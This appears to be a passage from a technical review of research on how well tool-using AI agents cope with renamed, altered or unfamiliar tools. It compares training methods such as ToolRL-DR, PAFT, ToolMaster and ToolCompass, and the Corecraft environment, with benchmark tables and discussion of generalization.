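A better interface doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't give the model a new ability to cope with unfamiliar tools. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that a model loses the gains from one harness when it is used with another. If Zheng and colleagues removed their aliases, GPT-5.4 mini would presumably fail the nine tasks again.

In some cases the harness takes over the difficult part. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate in the robot test rose further, from 67% to 85%, when it could hand over the grasping to a model trained for it, although GPT-6.1 Sol itself had not become any better at grasping.

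Some failures can be fixed without a better model. In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, Xu, Wen and Li (2026) attribute many failures in rule-governed tasks to mismatches between the model and its environment, and they improved agents by adapting the harness alone. For a company that controls its own tools, fixing confusing names is cheaper than retraining a model. However, *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the benefit of a harness for software engineering depends on the model and the kind of task, so the best choice varies.

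These repairs differ in how well they keep working when a tool changes again. An alias covers one altered name, so someone has to write another if the provider changes the name again. Constrained decoding needs no such upkeep because the server builds a new grammar from each supported schema it receives. It can therefore guarantee the form of a call to a tool that no model has seen, but the model still has to choose that tool and fill in the right values.

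## How far can broader training make agents robust?

Broader training makes small agents much more robust to most of the changes included in training and somewhat more robust to related changes. The benefit shrinks as situations differ more from those in training. Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and a few environments, so the effect of much more varied training is still uncertain.

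### An idea from robotics

A robot that learns in a simulator may fail in a real room because the friction, the lighting or the noise in its sensors is different there. In domain randomization, engineers vary these conditions widely in the simulator so that the real room probably falls within the range the robot has practiced. One of the early examples that Zhou and colleagues cite is a flying robot that learned without any real images.

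If ξ stands for one setting of the conditions and *p*(ξ) for the range the engineers choose, training looks for the parameters θ with the highest average reward:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[R(\pi_\theta,\xi)\big]$$

In ordinary training, ξ hardly varies. For an agent that calls tools, ξ could include the tools' names and descriptions, the other tools on the list, and the errors that calls return. The method gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range. An agent can also do badly in a rare condition inside the range, because the method maximizes an average.

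### Practice with altered tools

Zhou and colleagues started from ToolRL, an existing RL recipe that trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 ordinary requests. To make ToolRL-DR, they kept the recipe but replaced the requests with altered ones of 16 types, including reworded definitions, duplicate tools, and rival tools with misleading information about cost or speed. The training data were fixed text with no running tools, so the model got no training in recovering from a failed call.

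| Training of the 3B model | Clean score | Drop with duplicate or similar tools | Drop with misleading cost or speed | Drop after a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| SFT, ordinary requests | 59.8% | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| RL, ordinary requests | 63.8% | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| RL, half altered | 65.8% | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| RL, all altered | 64.3% | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

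Compared with RL on ordinary requests, the fully altered training reduced the score drop from misleading information by 12 points and the drop after a failed call by 8, without lowering the clean score. Both improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. Across all the altered tests, the model's average score rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, close to the 47.0% of a 14-billion-parameter model trained for tool use. But practice with duplicate tools made no difference, and Zhou and colleagues suspect the model is too small to tell them apart.

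The result for failed calls is the most surprising, because the model hadn't practiced them, but varied training mostly avoided harm that RL on ordinary requests had caused. The untrained model lost only 23.7 points, and ordinary RL made that loss larger. After a failed call, the untrained model succeeded 37% of the time, the model with ordinary RL 32%, and ToolRL-DR 41%. The SFT model succeeded only about 2% of the time, which is even worse than Lv and colleagues' SFT model did with error messages.

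ToolRL-DR mainly gave up less often than the model trained with ordinary RL. In 1,194 tests with a failed call, it wrote text instead of trying again 240 times, compared with 380 for the ordinary RL model. Wrong second calls rose slightly, from 428 to 462. Persistence helps after a timeout, but there is little sign that ToolRL-DR was better at working out what an error meant.

Most of the other tests used the same 16 types of change as the training, so they don't show how the model would handle a new type. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a model only on reworded text and extra tools. Its accuracy with misleading costs and speeds was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary RL. When they included misleading information in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training on other changes therefore produced a little over a third of the gain from training that included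 misleading information.

### Adding altered sessions to SFT

Lv and colleagues used a similar approach for SFT. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), replaces part of the recorded sessions with altered copies:

$$D_{\text{PAFT}}=(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{clean}}\ \cup\ \alpha\,G(D_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *G* makes the alterations and α is the altered share, normally 30%. The alterations have three components:

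- **Unexpected feedback:** a tool returns, for example, a notice that another tool has replaced it, and the session continues with a call that recovers.
- **Unsolvable tasks:** a tool fails, no other tool can do the job, and the session ends with a refusal.
- **New wording:** a language model rewrites tool names and descriptions or adds meaningless characters to them.

The table shows results after 800 training steps. The first three columns of figures show the share of its clean score that the model lost, and the last shows how often it correctly refused an unsolvable task.

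| Training data | Familiar name, forbidden use | Error names a replacement | New domain | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 50.4% | 45.3% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| With unexpected feedback | 30.1% | 3.2% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| With unsolvable tasks | 38.9% | 36.5% | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| With new wording | 14.9% | 34.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| With all three | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 99.6% |

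Lv and colleagues label the third column as reversed dependencies, but its figures match their results for the new domain, so it isn't clear that PAFT helps when the order of the tools is reversed.

The new wording reduced the loss in the test with forbidden tools from 50.4% to 14.9%, even though rewriting a name or description is a different change from forbidding a tool's usual use. The model had probably learned to rely more on descriptions. The other two components mostly improved results on tests that closely resembled them, such as an error that names a replacement.

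PAFT did worse on every test with 20% or 40% altered sessions than with 30%. The differences were small, and Lv and colleagues compared the shares on the same tests they used to report their results, so another set of tools might need a different mix.

### Scores that seem to improve when tools change

Lv and colleagues report that at step 200, early in PAFT's training, the model scored 28.6% above the clean baseline in the test with forbidden tools and 26.5% above it when an error named a replacement. Taken literally, these results mean the agent did better with tool problems than without them.

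A rising baseline probably explains why PAFT's apparent gain of 28.6% at step 200 became a loss of 4.1% by step 800. The summary of PAFT's results doesn't give the clean score behind each percentage, but the ordinary SFT model's clean score rose from 65.6% to 82.3% over those steps. If that is the baseline, PAFT scored about 84% with forbidden tools at step 200, 85% at step 400 and 79% at step 800. Its own score would then have changed only modestly, and the early figures would mean that PAFT learned the task faster than ordinary SFT.

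If the baseline is instead PAFT's own score on unaltered tasks, the model did much better on altered tasks than on unaltered ones, which would need another explanation. Publishing both scores would show whether this happened.

A model that learns to refuse may also refuse tasks it could solve. The reported refusal rates cover only unsolvable tasks, so they don't directly measure this. The model can't be giving up after every error, because it lost only 5.3% when the error named a replacement. It might still give up too early when another tool would work but no message identifies it. A test for this would need solvable and unsolvable versions of the same failure, and would count both unnecessary refusals and failures to refuse.

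### Learning a tool by trying it

An agent can also learn how an unfamiliar tool works by calling it. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with a method called ToolMaster. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote example sessions in which it tested the tools with sample inputs, then solved the task and corrected its mistakes. Smaller models learned to imitate these sessions and then trained with RL, which rewarded correct answers and formatting.

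Gao and colleagues describe a model that has a familiar `search` tool and a new one called `jokes_of_the_day`. A model used to `search` may call it again even though it returns nothing useful, while a model that tests both tools can find out that the new one works.

On StableToolBench, whose tools resemble those in training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.4% of tasks before ToolMaster training and 66.4% after. It solved 61.5% when the SFT sessions left out the tool tests and corrections. The two benchmarks below come from outside the training data. TMDB uses a movie database's tools, and ToolHop requires chains of calls.

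| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, TMDB | Qwen2.5-7B, ToolHop | Qwen3-8B, TMDB | Qwen3-8B, ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 16.7% | 79.0% | 38.6% |
| SFT on ordinary successful sessions | 65.0% | 27.4% | 70.0% | 43.7% |
| ToolMaster | 86.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 45.0% |

Ordinary SFT lowered both models' TMDB scores, while ToolMaster raised them. The newer Qwen3-8B gained much less from ToolMaster, perhaps because it was already better with unfamiliar tools.

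Gao and colleagues also sorted ToolHop's tools by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools. When a task needed both familiar and unfamiliar tools, the model trained without tool tests called the familiar ones more often. The ToolMaster model called both kinds about equally often, and its advantage was larger on tasks with at least one unfamiliar tool. This is fairly direct evidence of a skill that carries over to new tools. However, the comparison model was trained without the corrections as well as the tool tests, so either could be responsible.

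Testing tools takes extra time and can change real data. An agent that tries out `create_event` with sample inputs puts a fake appointment in the user's calendar. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend strict safeguards or an isolated test environment for tools that can change data.

### Exploring without wasting calls

Excessive exploration can use up an agent's budget before it finishes the task. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps. They used RL to train Qwen3.5 models on 90 tasks that did not need the simulated Amazon or Gmail. Of the test tasks, 417 needed at least one of these two apps and 168 needed neither.

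| Training | 4B, known apps | 4B, new apps | 9B, known apps | 9B, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3% | 56.8% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| MatchTIR | 69.1% | 54.0% | 75.6% | 58.3% |
| ToolMaster | 60.1% | 57.6% | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| PAFT, adapted to RL | 60.1% | 51.6% | Not given | Not given |
| ToolCompass | 70.6% | 64.8% | 78.2% | 70.0% |

MatchTIR rewards calls that match a known solution. This helped with known apps but hurt with new ones, where the agent explored too little. In one task, agents had to buy earphones and choose the cheaper of two ways to wrap them. The MatchTIR agent stopped after 15 calls without trying to check out. The GRPO agent found the prices but wasted 16 of its 35 calls and ran out of turns. The ToolCompass agent placed the order in 29 calls.

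ToolCompass tries to direct exploration toward suitable tools. After GRPO, the model's hidden states grouped calls mainly by app, so a search on Amazon was closer to other Amazon calls than to a search on Spotify. Fang and colleagues had a language model sort AppWorld's functions into 14 classes, such as deleting something or searching a list. Training then turns the hidden state of each call into a direction *z* and compares it with the typical direction μ<sub>k</sub> of each class *k*:

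$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mu_c^{\top}z/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mu_k^{\top}z/\tau)}$$

Here *c* is the call's actual class and τ is a constant set to 0.4. The loss is small when *z* points toward its own class and away from the others. If there are only two classes, and *z* has a similarity of 0.8 to its own and 0.2 to the other, the fraction is about 0.82. A second term pushes the classes further apart. Training adds both terms to the usual RL objective, and the trained agent needs no extra computation.

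On tasks with new apps, the GRPO agent made an average of 12.8 exploratory calls that gave it no new information, compared with 4.1 for the ToolCompass agent. The ToolCompass agent also made more useful exploratory calls, averaging 12.6 compared with 10.5. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the calls.

ToolCompass also helped with functions missing from training. On another benchmark, Fang and colleagues left three of nine function classes, including calculation, out of training. ToolCompass scored 60.4% on tasks that needed them, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. But in AppWorld, the training made the smaller model a better agent generally without making it less sensitive to novelty. Its gap between known and new apps grew from 1.5 to 5.9 points because it improved on both, but more on the known ones.

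The same tests also raise doubts about the other methods. On new apps, ToolMaster was less than a point better than plain GRPO, and PAFT was 5 points worse. Fang and colleagues adapted both methods themselves, and Lv and colleagues had designed PAFT for SFT and altered tools, not new apps. The results suggest that gains in one setting may not appear in another, but they don't overturn the original findings.

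### A reading skill or a longer list of familiar tools?

Varied training should help agents handle the kinds of changes they practiced. It should also help with changes that the developers left out of training if it teaches a general skill of reading new tools, but not much if it only adds to the set of familiar tools. The studies of small models support something between these two possibilities.

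The strongest evidence that training can teach a reading skill comes from training that varies names. Training on PAFT's new wording helped the model follow descriptions that contradicted a familiar name. Training on Lin and colleagues' random move names, or on the varied interfaces in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, also helped models handle changes they had not seen in training.

A likely reason is that such training makes memorizing useless. If a tool's name changes from task to task, only reading the definition works.

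The same reasoning predicts that changing the names won't teach a model to notice errors or refuse impossible tasks. In PAFT's results, the new wording alone helped only a little when an error message included a replacement, and the model still almost never refused. Variety therefore seems to teach several separate skills, each of which carries over to changes that require it.

ToolRL-DR's persistence after failed calls fits this picture less well, since none of the changes practiced in training involved errors. But part of that result was only that ToolRL-DR avoided the harm caused by ordinary RL, and retrying requires less understanding than following an error message.

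Larger models may have the same limits, since GPT-5 improved only modestly on AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions despite its practice with broken tools.

### A simulated workplace

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, trained a much larger model in one detailed environment, Corecraft. They work for Surge AI, which built Corecraft. The environment simulates the customer support department of an online computer-parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies.

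The environment includes some of the traps of real business software. For example, its search tool returns at most ten results without indicating that there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all the orders for a product in November, it received exactly ten, going back only to November 18, and treated the list as complete.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks with a version of GRPO. Experts wrote a list of requirements for each task, and the reward was the share of these requirements that a language model judged the final answer to meet.

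| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Toolathlon, average success | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Toolathlon, success in all three runs | 9.3% | 17.6% |

Toolathlon is the hardest test of generalization here because its 108 tasks use 604 tools and include work unlike customer support, such as managing servers and grading coursework. The model succeeded in 22 more of the 324 runs, and the number of tasks it solved every time rose from 10 to 19. With only 108 tasks, chance could account for part of the gain.

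GLM's gain on Toolathlon was 60% as large as its gain on new Corecraft tasks. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model gained only 8% as much in other environments as in its own. The much larger GLM may generalize better, or it may have had less to learn about its own environment's format. The tests also differed, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

Mehta and colleagues credit the improvement to Corecraft's realism, varied tasks and expert grading, but they didn't train the model in a simpler environment for comparison. The model may also have learned to be more thorough, since its average number of turns on Toolathlon rose from 27.9 to 33.2. They didn't compare its scores with original and altered tools, so it's unclear whether the model became less brittle or just more capable.

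### Would thousands of environments be enough?

Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, argued in 2025 that training on enough of them would produce agents that generalize broadly. It based this on an analogy with language models. Earlier models usually needed fine-tuning for each task, while GPT-3, trained on a huge range of text, could attempt new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expects a similar change in RL once developers train on thousands of environments instead of a small number. If it is right, brittleness with new tools is largely a result of narrow training and should fade as training broadens.

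In Xi and colleagues' results, training in a second environment didn't reliably help models in unfamiliar ones, which gives some reason for caution. Models that trained in the simulated shop and then in another environment gained 10 to 16 points in the crafting game. But when a model trained in the crafting game and then in the BabyAI grid world, its score in the shop fell from 38.3% to 23.0%. The order of training also mattered, since models that trained in BabyAI before the quiz, instead of after it, scored 16 points higher in the crafting game and 10 points higher in the ALFWorld household.

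A model trained on all five environments did well in all of them, whether it learned them together or one after another. This shows that one model can hold many skills at once. It doesn't show that the model became better at unfamiliar environments, because the model wasn't tested on a sixth.

Experiments with two or five training environments are too small to refute a prediction about training on thousands. GPT-3's abilities would also have been hard to predict from models trained on two or five kinds of text. Corecraft suggests that a large model can learn more from a single environment than the small models did.

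A more serious objection is that a thousand environments may vary less than one would expect from their number. GPT-3 was trained on internet text that millions of people wrote for their own purposes, whereas a company that builds environments may reuse the same harness, naming style and kind of error message in all of them. A model could then learn to treat those shared features as permanent, much as Lin and colleagues' models learned one set of names for the moves. Training on more environments of the same kind would reinforce this.

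Current commercial models have probably trained on many tools, yet GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong tool five times as often after Qi and colleagues renamed the right one. This is weak evidence against Mechanize's prediction, because the model had reasoning turned off and OpenAI hasn't published how many environments it used in training or how much they varied.

Researchers could test the effect of variety directly by training copies of one model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 versions of the same tools, with the total amount of practice held constant. They would then test each copy on kinds of change that appeared in none of the versions. If the drop in performance on these new changes kept shrinking as the number of versions grew, the model would be learning a general skill from the variety. If the drop leveled off while the drop on practiced changes kept shrinking, the variety would mostly be adding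 to what the model already knows.
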